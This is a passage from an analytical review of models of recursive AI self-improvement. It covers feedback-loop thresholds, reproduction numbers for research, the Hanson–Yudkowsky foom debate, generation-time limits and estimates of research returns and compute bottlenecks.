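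For progress to keep accelerating, the returns on efficiency and capability must both be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks reserved for people limit progress. On Tadepalli's assumptions about how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another, unlimited AI labour could raise research capacity only about sixfold while half the tasks still needed people. With a tenth of the tasks reserved for people, the limit would be about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, leaving too little for each. Tadepalli's central estimates put the return on efficiency much closer to 1 than the return on capability.

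In this model, the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. A loop can therefore pass the gain threshold without passing the independence threshold, even with a fixed number of human researchers. This requires the human share to shrink fast enough.

### Multiplying along the loop

Cunningham and colleagues state the threshold in a form that does not depend on Jones's exact equation. They wanted to forecast whether AI capabilities would accelerate, which matters to METR (2026) because METR assesses the risks of future systems. They draw the research process as a network of arrows. Each arrow represents an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another.

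Their basic network has two loops. In the main one, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI discovers better algorithms faster. The strength of this loop is the product of its elasticities. If 1 per cent more efficiency makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up discovery by 0.6 per cent, the strength is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. The other loop is the direct effect of existing discoveries on further ones. Jones writes its strength as 1 − β, which is 0.5 when β = 0.5.

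Growth keeps accelerating if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. In this example they add up to 0.8, so growth slows down. If 1 per cent more efficiency made AI a full 1 per cent more capable, the main loop would double in strength to 0.6, the total would be 1.1, and growth would accelerate. The fully automated Jones model is a special case in which the main loop has strength λ. Adding 1 − β gives a total of 1 + λ − β, which is the growth exponent p.

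The same condition can also be written as a product:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

This shows why r above 1 may not be enough. When AI does all the research in the Jones model, the last two factors multiply to 1, so the loop's strength equals r. While people and experiments still provide much of the research effort, those factors may multiply to only 0.5. A loop with r = 1.6 would then have a strength of 0.8, below the threshold. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues put the loop below the threshold in 2026, though it was getting stronger.

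Elasticities can also change as research proceeds. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Repeatedly halving the computing power that process needs reduces the total from 100 to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25. The total never falls below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double, however much AI improves that process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. A low ceiling on performance has the same effect. A routine that already runs a chip at half its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

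Acceleration may also stay narrow, because the loop needs only the abilities that help find better algorithms. AI might improve rapidly at these while its other abilities lag. Cunningham and colleagues think this is the more likely form of acceleration in the near term, since algorithms, like mathematics and software, are comparatively easy to check.

### A reproduction number for research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. An infection spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average. Burtsev's reproduction number for AI research is

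R = χa ÷ σ.

Here a is the feedback, or how strongly an increase in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the fraction of this potential that survives testing, review and integration into the next system. The hardening rate σ measures how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

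Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen. On that scale, the automated Jones model has feedback λ and hardening rate β, so if no feedback is lost, R is λ ÷ β, which is r. Burtsev adds χ, the share of the potential feedback that a laboratory uses. With a = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, a laboratory that uses half of it has R = 0.8, and one that uses three-quarters has R = 1.2.

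The two laboratories could be using the same AI model. In this framework, R depends on the rest of the development process as well as the model, so no level of intelligence is enough by itself to cross the threshold. The threshold doesn't measure autonomy either. People may check every change and still let most of the useful ones through, while a fully automated process may waste its output on changes that fail.

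Fast progress is not a sign that a laboratory has passed the threshold. Suppose a laboratory gets a small lead from a lucky discovery, and the growing difficulty of research erodes that lead by 20 per cent a year. If R is 0.95, feedback restores 19 per cent a year, so the lead shrinks by 1 per cent a year. If the laboratory then hires people and buys chips until its research goes twice as fast, the figures become 40 and 38 per cent. Capability rises twice as fast, but the lead still shrinks. Burtsev acknowledges that extra computing power could also raise R in practice, for example by letting the laboratory test more of the AI's proposals.

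When a feedback loop's gain is close to 1, it is easy to miss the point at which it rises above 1, and a delay before improvements feed back into research makes that point even harder to see. To detect it, researchers would have to estimate two things separately over several development cycles: how much improvements speed up research, and how much harder further improvements become to find.

So far, σ has been constant. Burtsev also considers a finite frontier, a limit that a given approach to AI can get close to but not exceed. The difficulty of research grows without bound as AI nears the frontier, so R must eventually fall below 1 as long as the feedback stays limited. The next table gives the results of Burtsev's simulations, along with the highest value of R, calculated from the same equations. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broadly competent AI, halfway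 to the frontier, and superintelligence 80 per cent of the way there.

| Feedback (a) | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

These are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the 24-year starting point to match expert surveys. Nobody has measured the feedback strengths directly, so Burtsev chose values that show different kinds of behaviour.

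In the row with a = 3, R starts at 0.75 and passes 1 as a growing share of the AI's work proves usable. It peaks at 1.06, then drops below 1 again when the system is only 30 per cent of the way to the frontier. Although R is below 1 for most of the way, the system reaches superintelligence in about a quarter of the time it would take without feedback. Even with a = 0.5, where R never gets near 1, feedback saves 22 years. The strength of the feedback therefore matters both below and above the threshold, and crossing it causes no sudden jump.

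In the Jones model, λ and β never change, so a loop that crosses the threshold stays above it, whereas with a finite frontier the loop eventually falls back below it. The scaffold experiments look more like the finite-frontier case, since most levelled off while the language model stayed fixed. But a new architecture or training method may move the frontier by opening up new improvements, which would raise R again. Burtsev suggests that AI could go through several bursts in this way. Nobody knows how far away the frontier is for AI research as a whole.

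### Chalmers's premise and Bostrom's ratio

Philosophers had been arguing about the same threshold in less mathematical terms. Chalmers also states his proportionality thesis formally, where G measures some ability of a machine and G′ is the highest G among all the machines it could create. Under the thesis, a machine with 10 per cent more G than another also has at least 10 per cent more G′. If people can build a machine 1.1 times as able as themselves, each generation can then be at least 1.1 times as able as the last, so ability can grow a hundredfold within 49 generations.

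In the growth equation, a system with capability A that takes one unit of time to build its successor reaches about A × (1 + kA^{p−1}). The factor in brackets stays constant or rises as A grows only if p is at least 1, so the thesis assumes that p is at least 1, which is the point in dispute.

The thesis also leaves the speed of growth open. *Why AI may not foom* treats the thesis as an equation for compound interest. With continuous compounding, ability doubles in about 70 years if it grows at 1 per cent a year, but in just over eight months at 100 per cent a year.

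Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but replies that a small difference in ability can make a huge difference to what someone designs. He suggests that Turing was not vastly more intelligent than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. This is good evidence that research responds strongly to ability, but weaker evidence about the threshold. Turing and the average person faced the same undiscovered ideas, whereas a machine's successor faces those left after its predecessor has found the easiest ones. The example is therefore evidence about the feedback a in Burtsev's ratio, but not about the hardening rate σ.

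The choice of scale matters here too, as Chalmers acknowledges. Successive machines that score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some measure of ability satisfy the proportionality thesis, but on a logarithmic scale the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4 and violate it. Ord finds the same ambiguity in the progress of chess programs, which looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

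Thorstad therefore requires a singularity hypothesis to specify which quantity's growth it claims will accelerate. But if a quantity blows up, passing every finite value before a fixed date, so does its logarithm. Ord therefore finds that the condition for a blow-up is the same for a wide range of measures. The condition for faster-than-exponential growth does depend on the measure. Even a blow-up can be less dramatic than it sounds. The average time a system works before making a mistake could become infinite on a certain date, which would only mean that the system had reached 100 per cent reliability on that kind of task.

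Chalmers tries to avoid the difficulty by replacing intelligence with specific abilities. Greater programming ability might lead to still greater programming ability, for instance, and other abilities might rise with it. This makes the argument easier to test, but the argument then depends on how closely the abilities are linked. The narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe raises the same issue.

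The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed another formula in his 2014 book on superintelligence. As *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, sets it out,

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. The formula is close to a definition, so it can't be wrong, but it predicts nothing until someone specifies how the two quantities change as intelligence rises.

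Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, p is 1 and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, p is 0 and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as 1 divided by intelligence, p is 2 and intelligence in the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. An accelerating loop therefore requires recalcitrance to keep falling as the system improves, and with crowding it would have to fall even faster.

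Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low around human level, partly because a machine that learned to read could quickly absorb everything people had written on the internet. But a gain like this happens only once. If it permanently halves recalcitrance, it doubles k and leaves p unchanged, so growth is faster but no more likely to accelerate. Language models have also used up much of this gain, since they learn from internet text from the start.

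### One laboratory or many

All these formulas can describe a single program, a laboratory or the whole world. The economist Robin Hanson thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion usually goes wrong in choosing which of these to describe. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the point on a blog in 2008 and later published the exchange as a book. Yudkowsky thought one AI project might find a few deep insights, apply them to its own system, and pull far ahead of the rest of the world before anyone could catch up. Both called this "foom".

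Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help it make better tools. He compared it with the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to make his team more productive with computers and use the gains to build better computer tools. Engelbart's group invented the mouse but didn't take over the computer industry. Its ideas spread, and other people improved on them.

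In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argues that academic subjects often seem to rest on a few simple principles, while organisms and industries improve through many small changes. He expects intelligence to improve in the same way as organisms and industries. He adds that human language and culture seem to have come from several modest changes to the brain, with no clear break in its architecture. If intelligence does improve through many small changes, a project that makes one brilliant discovery still depends on thousands of others, most of which people elsewhere will make.

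Hanson accepts that growth could become extremely fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply, quotes his view that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, may within a few centuries double every few months. He thinks past doubling times were steady because single innovations are usually tiny compared with the economy. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether one small part of the world could accelerate alone.

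Burtsev's model helps to separate the two questions. It gives each laboratory a reproduction number for its own improvements and further numbers for the improvements it picks up from others. In a network of ten laboratories, for example, a discovery worth 100 in one might lead to further improvements worth 11 in that laboratory and 11 in each of the other nine. Each laboratory on its own has a reproduction number of 0.11, far below the gain threshold. But together the ten turn 100 into 110, then 121, then 133, so the network has passed the threshold even though no single laboratory has.

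Hanson's picture of many small, widely shared innovations is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion across a whole industry. It still counts heavily against a lone program rewriting its own code and leaving everyone behind, because in this example any laboratory that cut itself off from the others would stall. Yudkowsky's version requires a single project with a reproduction number above 1, which would be more plausible if a few insights mattered far more than the rest and were hard to copy.

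Burtsev also simulated different kinds of network. Three open competitors, each below the threshold, shared their improvements freely and took 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. Three secretive laboratories took 6.1 years, even though they put in 25 per cent more research effort and one of them started exactly at the threshold. The result depends on how much sharing Burtsev assumed, so it shows only a possible effect of openness.

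Laboratories could also share less as AI research becomes more valuable. If each of the ten laboratories guarded its discoveries more closely, so that a discovery worth 100 led to improvements worth only 8 in each of the others, the network's reproduction number would drop from 1.1 to 0.83. The runaway would end even if the AI systems, and how well each laboratory used its own discoveries, stayed the same.

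## How fast the loop can run

The reproduction number of a loop doesn't measure how long each round takes. With a reproduction number of 1.2, a small lead grows about sixfold in ten rounds. That takes ten weeks if a round lasts a week and ten years if it lasts a year. The earliest equations for an intelligence explosion relied on the rounds getting shorter.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

In 1985 the cost of computing was halving about every four years. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Once machines did as much computer science as people, costs would halve in two years instead of four. Cheaper computing would then make it possible to run more artificial scientists.

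Let c be the size of the whole community compared with the human one, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both starting at 1. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c.

R is yearly spending on artificial scientists, scaled so that spending 1 in a year would buy the equivalent of the human community at the starting price. The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years when c stays at 1.

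For any positive R, c becomes infinite on a definite date. This takes just over four and a half years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1, and about 21 and a half years if R is 0.01, so spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff called the date the "infinity point" but did not take the infinity literally. He thought a hundredfold increase within the 11 years was very likely, as long as engineers kept finding new technologies to make computing cheaper.

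Ord reduces the idea to a series. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and researchers who run on the faster computers need half as long for the next, the doublings take

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if a new generation of hardware takes at least three months to build, however fast its designers think, the first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, and each later one also takes three months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed grows 16-fold a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. Ten years after the start they are about 540 million times as fast, but their speed never becomes infinite.

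In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the least speed-up that would produce a blow-up, in which knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. In his model, people add to the world's knowledge at a steady rate and computers add to it at a rate proportional to their speed. If computer speed grows in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If speed grows with the square of knowledge, perhaps because computers become both faster and more numerous, there is a blow-up. The same difference appears in a series of machine generations. If the first generation takes a year and the nth works n times as fast, the total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. If the nth works n² times as fast, the whole infinite series takes about 1.64 years.

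A blow-up can also be too distant to matter. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, shows that the date moves further away as the growth exponent falls toward 1 but stays finite for any exponent above 1. If k and the starting capability are both 1, an exponent of 1.01 puts the blow-up a century away, and for most of that century growth would be hard to tell from an exponential.

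### Steps in place of a smooth curve

In the growth equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord objects that real feedback arrives in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps, each lasting about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the room. A smooth curve describes this well enough because the steps are short, but in AI research they can last months or years.

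If A_n is capability after n rounds, the stepped version of a growth law is

A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n),

where f gives the improvement that a system of that capability can make in one round. Take f(A) = A², which corresponds to a growth exponent of 2. Starting from 1, the smooth equation blows up after one unit of time. If each round takes one unit, the stepped version goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and passes ten trillion on the sixth round. Yet it never blows up, because only finitely many rounds come before any date and each adds a finite amount.

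A blow-up therefore requires the rounds to get shorter. Let T_n be the generation time of round n. Ord proves that capability passes every finite value before a fixed date if and only if

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the improvements from all the rounds add up without limit.

The proof is short. If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date. If the second fails, capability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every level before then. Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about completing infinitely many steps.

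Success on one condition cannot make up for failure on the other, and Ord shows how sharp this is with two examples. A loop in which round n takes 1/n years does not blow up, even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. A loop in which round n takes 1/n^{1.01} years does blow up, even if round n adds only 1/n to A.

Judging by the figures, though, a blow-up seems a poor guide to what matters. Starting from 1, the first loop reaches a number with 620 digits after four rounds, or about two years and a month. The second completes a trillion rounds in about 25 years, for a total gain of about 28. It reaches infinity in roughly a century, but only if its rounds become far too short for any physical process.

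If improvement is continuous and follows a power law, all faster-than-exponential growth ends in a blow-up. When improvement comes in discrete steps, growth is faster than exponential whenever the gain stays above 1, but a blow-up also requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough. Ord thinks they almost certainly cannot, because each kind of improvement seems to need some minimum time. Faster-than-exponential growth without a blow-up is a narrow special case in the continuous equations, but if Ord is right, it is the normal form of an accelerating loop.

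### Why doubling time misleads

People who track AI progress often quote a doubling time. It combines the length of a round with the amount the round achieves:

doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(improvement factor).

A one-second round that doubles capability has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it. Suppose each round takes six months and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from six months to three, then to six weeks, then to about three weeks. The loop still runs only twice a year, even though someone extending the trend in doubling times might predict a blow-up within months.

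Rising growth rates are misleading in the same way. If some measure of AI grew 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third, and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but remain finite at every future date. Ord adds that both conditions in the theorem concern the whole future of the loop, so no measurement over a finite period can confirm or rule out a blow-up. Evidence that generation times are falling, and an estimate of how far they can fall, would be more informative than another point on a growth curve.

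Shorter rounds can also accelerate growth, independently of the gain threshold. Suppose every round improves a system by 10 per cent, so the gain is exactly 1. The first round takes a year, and each later round takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Growth speeds up from 10 per cent a year to more than threefold a year over about nine years, then stays at that rate. At the end of year ten, the system is about 23 times as capable as at the start. Without the one-month minimum, its capability would grow without limit as the end of year ten approached.

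Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have roughly this shape. Capability first grows exponentially at a human pace, then accelerates as automation shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, capability grows exponentially again, but much faster, until it levels off near some limit.

### The limit that a delay imposes

Burtsev arrives at a speed limit from a different model, in which an improvement raises research productivity only after a delay, τ. The delay covers everything that happens before a better system is at work on the next one. If the reproduction number R is above 1, a small lead grows, but its growth rate always stays below

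ln(R) ÷ τ.

At very high research throughput, the laboratory uses each improvement almost as soon as it arrives, so the lead multiplies by R once per delay. If R = 2 and the delay is half a year, the lead doubles every half year at best.

Greater throughput brings the laboratory closer to this limit but not past it. If its lead now doubles every 16 months, Burtsev's equation gives a doubling time of about seven months at ten times the throughput and just over six at a hundred times. Cutting the delay to one month would lower the limit to one month. The delay matters even more when R is close to 1. With R = 1.1 and a half-year delay, a lead takes at least three years and seven months to double. Delayed neutrons similarly slowed the growth of the chain reaction in Fermi's pile.

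The formula limits how fast a lead compounds, not the overall pace of progress, which extra research can raise directly. Burtsev's simulations all use a half-year delay, yet the interval between AGI and superintelligence falls from 72 years to 53, 12, 2.7 and finally 0.45 years as feedback gets stronger. The parameters are again illustrative.

The last interval is shorter than the delay, so nothing the simulated AGI discovers can improve research before superintelligence arrives. The whole jump therefore relies on feedback from systems that were not yet AGI. A minimum generation time prevents many rounds of compounding within a few months, but one round can still bring a very large change.

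A short delay also does not make up for weak feedback. In Burtsev's comparison, the three secretive laboratories had a shorter delay than the three open ones (0.3 years against 0.5) but took more than twice as long to get from AGI to superintelligence.

There may be a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up progress. In the Jones model with λ = 0.8, progress becomes a thousand times as fast with about 5,600 times as many researchers, and adding more can make it arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) rejects this unlimited speedup in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, arguing that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds.

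AI research has the same difficulty. If a project needs a hundred one-day experiments, each designed from the results of the last, it takes a hundred days no matter how many chips it has. Faster chips would help, and so would a way of predicting results without running every experiment. Trammell uses the term "parallelisation technology" for tools that let more researchers work usefully at once, and distinguishes three cases. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual models hold. If it lags behind that supply but outpaces the rest of technology, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

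Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time, to see at what size adding more agents stops helping. Automated researchers should at least be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share every result.

### How long a round takes now

According to Ord, the loops that might contribute to an explosion take anywhere from seconds to decades. Changing a scaffold is among the fastest, because an agent can write a new prompt or tool in seconds. Testing the change on real tasks takes longer and usually determines how fast the loop runs.

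Fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights of an existing model, can be done in hours. Cursor, which makes programming software, continually retrains its coding model Composer on how users respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. The system collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks the new version for lost abilities and releases it.

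A five-hour cycle could in principle run about 1,750 times a year. If every round made the model 0.1 per cent better, it would end the year nearly six times as good. Jackson and colleagues report modest gains. In a comparison involving users, 2.28 per cent more of the agent's edits survived in their code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent, and responses came about 10 per cent sooner. A better Composer does not obviously shorten the cycle, because the system has to wait for people to react. They now usually do so within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to arrive less often as agents take on longer tasks, so greater capability may lengthen the cycle.

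Training a large model from scratch takes months, and the runs have been getting longer. The research organisation Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A run can become too long to be worth starting, because a laboratory that waits can use better methods and chips. If these together become g times as efficient each year, a run of L years that must end on a given date achieves an amount proportional to

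L ÷ g^L,

which is greatest when L = 1 ÷ ln g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and the computing power a dollar buys 1.35-fold. This makes g about 4.05 and the longest worthwhile run about 8.6 months. On current trends, the leading runs reach that length around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

According to this formula, faster progress would shorten training runs, but only slowly. If AI raised algorithmic progress from threefold to thirtyfold a year, the longest worthwhile run would fall to a little over three months. Reducing it to a week would require methods and chips together to improve more than 10²²-fold a year. Laboratories might choose shorter runs for other reasons, but so far runs have been getting longer, while the Zeno condition requires them to get shorter.

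The training run is also only the last step in a longer process. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list earlier steps, including running experiments at several scales, producing synthetic data, and training whole models that companies never release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds writing evaluations, building infrastructure, catching bugs and fitting a successful idea into the main run, and notes that a failure at any step can delay the loop. Security can delay it too. In summer 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. That is a small part of a nine-month run, but long enough for a loop like Composer's to repeat about 67 times.

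The time between releases is a poor guide to generation time. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 six weeks after GPT-5.4, according to the blog monkfrom.earth. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the end of a two-year research effort. Both can be true because projects overlap. If every model took two years and a new one came out every six weeks, about 17 would be in progress at once. GPT-5.4 could have helped engineers finish GPT-5.5, but it could not have influenced research decisions made two years earlier. A single model can therefore feed back into research after several different delays.

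Hardware has the longest loop. Ord gives the example of a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest circuits on chips. Designing one could take decades. Expanding the stock of computing power may lengthen the loop further, even before any shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in the stock adds a year to the wait for more.

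The short loops cannot replace the long ones. Suppose an agent can make its model 50 per cent better at research by rewriting the scaffold, but the improvements then run out, as they did in most of the experiments with frozen models. Making those improvements in a day instead of a month saves about a month, but the laboratory must still wait for a new model. Ord expects the fastest loops to level off quickly because each covers only a small part of what makes AI better at research. The overall pace then depends on the slowest step that further progress requires.

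### Rapid compared with what?

Growth can be extremely fast without a blow-up. Ord considers a tenfold speed-up, in which each year brings what would have been a decade of progress. If algorithms ordinarily become three times as efficient each year, they would become about 59,000 times as efficient in a single year. The growth would still be exponential, at a constant rate after the initial speed-up.

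A claim that AI becomes "twice as intelligent" every six months is much harder to interpret. Ord points out that researchers disagree about what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, regards it as how efficiently a system learns new abilities, so a model that does more only because it trained on more data is not necessarily more intelligent. Even if everyone ranked AI systems in the same order, the ranking would not show how far apart they were, so the meaning of "twice as intelligent" would still depend on the choice of scale.

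Bostrom suggested that the intelligence of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months. Thorstad, according to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper, replies that fifty years of hardware progress have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. Nobody disputes that computing power grew exponentially, but whether intelligence grew more slowly depends on the scale used for intelligence. Both arguments are weaker because neither Bostrom nor Thorstad can settle the choice of scale by measurement.

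Narrower measures are easier to define but leave a lot out. METR's time horizon estimates the length of tasks an AI system can complete reliably, measured by how long they take people. A system with an infinite time horizon might still learn slowly or lack originality. Likewise, unlimited computing power might not make current methods work in subjects where no program can check the answers.

Some claims about speed don't require a numerical scale of intelligence. An observer can judge whether AI covered ten years' progress in one by ranking systems and estimating when each level would have arrived without AI's help, though that estimate is difficult. Generation time is even easier to measure because it is a length of time and doesn't depend on what intelligence is. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report their current generation times, especially for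 the initial training of models and the reinforcement learning that follows.

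## Diminishing returns and shortages of compute and data

Self-improvement with short rounds still stalls if each round achieves less than the last, or if the process uses up a resource it cannot replace. Sceptics expect AI research to face at least one of these problems, and they can point to a long record of them in other fields.

### Ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that it took more and more researchers to keep up a steady rate of progress in farming, medicine and computer chips. The density of transistors on chips doubled about every two years for four decades, but by the end this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

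AI research has used up some easy gains too. Tadepalli cites removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data as examples. A laboratory can make each improvement only once.

But a loop can accelerate even as improvements get harder. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about 4.2 times. The equivalent of r for chips, doublings of density per doubling of effort, was nearly 5, even though each doubling of density took more research than the one before. People did that research, and denser chips did not supply more chip designers, so chip progress did not take off on its own. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of designers, a return of nearly 5 would have been far more than enough for progress to accelerate.

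El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that if AI is improving itself, the effort behind each improvement should fall. As evidence, El Louadi notes that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But by 2025 the best models were close to the maximum score, so the gains had to shrink. El Louadi also overlooks that a self-improvement loop can accelerate while each improvement takes more effort, as long as AI supplies the extra effort faster than the need for it grows.

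### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate whether AI software improves faster than research effort grows by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort, a ratio called r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) used rates of progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured effort by the number of human researchers in each field. It found that software probably improved faster than effort grew, which puts r above 1. Ege Erdil and colleagues had surveyed such estimates in 2024. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) describe this evidence as imperfect and mixed, but compatible with acceleration.

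Counting only people can make r look too high, because laboratories were also buying more chips for experiments. If efficiency rises 2.5-fold in a year while the number of researchers doubles, r is about 1.3 when researchers are the only measure of effort. If experimental computing power also triples and takes two-thirds of the budget, total effort grows about 2.6-fold and r drops to 0.95.

Cunningham and colleagues count both staff and chips as research effort, and estimate that each has roughly tripled every year. They use a 2024 study's estimate that algorithmic efficiency has also tripled every year, so their r is about 1. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth, and r depends heavily on which estimate is chosen. The last column below gives the r that each implies if research effort triples every year. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model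 learns to predict text.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages | 2.1 |

Effort may also have begun to grow faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left out this growth because the share was probably still small and their efficiency figure dates from 2024.

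The most optimistic recent figures come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that once AI did all the research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range and nothing else ran short. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

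Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimated return on capability, which reflects how fast AI takes over tasks that only people could do before, is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns have to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain quantities at random many times, this happened in 49 per cent of the draws. The share was zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. The model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so the 49 per cent figure excludes the effect of any shortage of chips for experiments or training.

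All these estimates share a further weakness. Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually infer it from whatever improvement in capability the growth of computing power does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which

capability = T × min(A, T).

Here T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A is larger than T, capability equals T², so tripling the computing power raises capability ninefold. The usual method would attribute a threefold gain to the chips and another threefold gain to better algorithms, even though no algorithm had improved. If the supply of chips then stopped growing, this apparent algorithmic progress would stop too. The first two rows of the table suggest a milder version of this effect, since efficiency grew faster for large models than for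 small ones. An r measured while computing power was growing quickly may therefore be too high for a loop running on a fixed stock of chips.

### More thought, the same number of experiments

A laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips can choose its experiments more carefully, but it cannot run many more of them. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its computing power per researcher when computing power becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages.

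Let E be the computing power available for experiments, L the amount of research labour, and s the elasticity of substitution. If the two inputs have equal weight, economists commonly write

research effort = (½E^{(s−1)/s} + ½L^{(s−1)/s})^{s/(s−1)}.

If both inputs start at 1 and labour is then multiplied by 1,000, research effort becomes 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/1,000), or about 2, when s is 0.5. When s is 2, it becomes (½ + ½ × √1,000)², or about 266.

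| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

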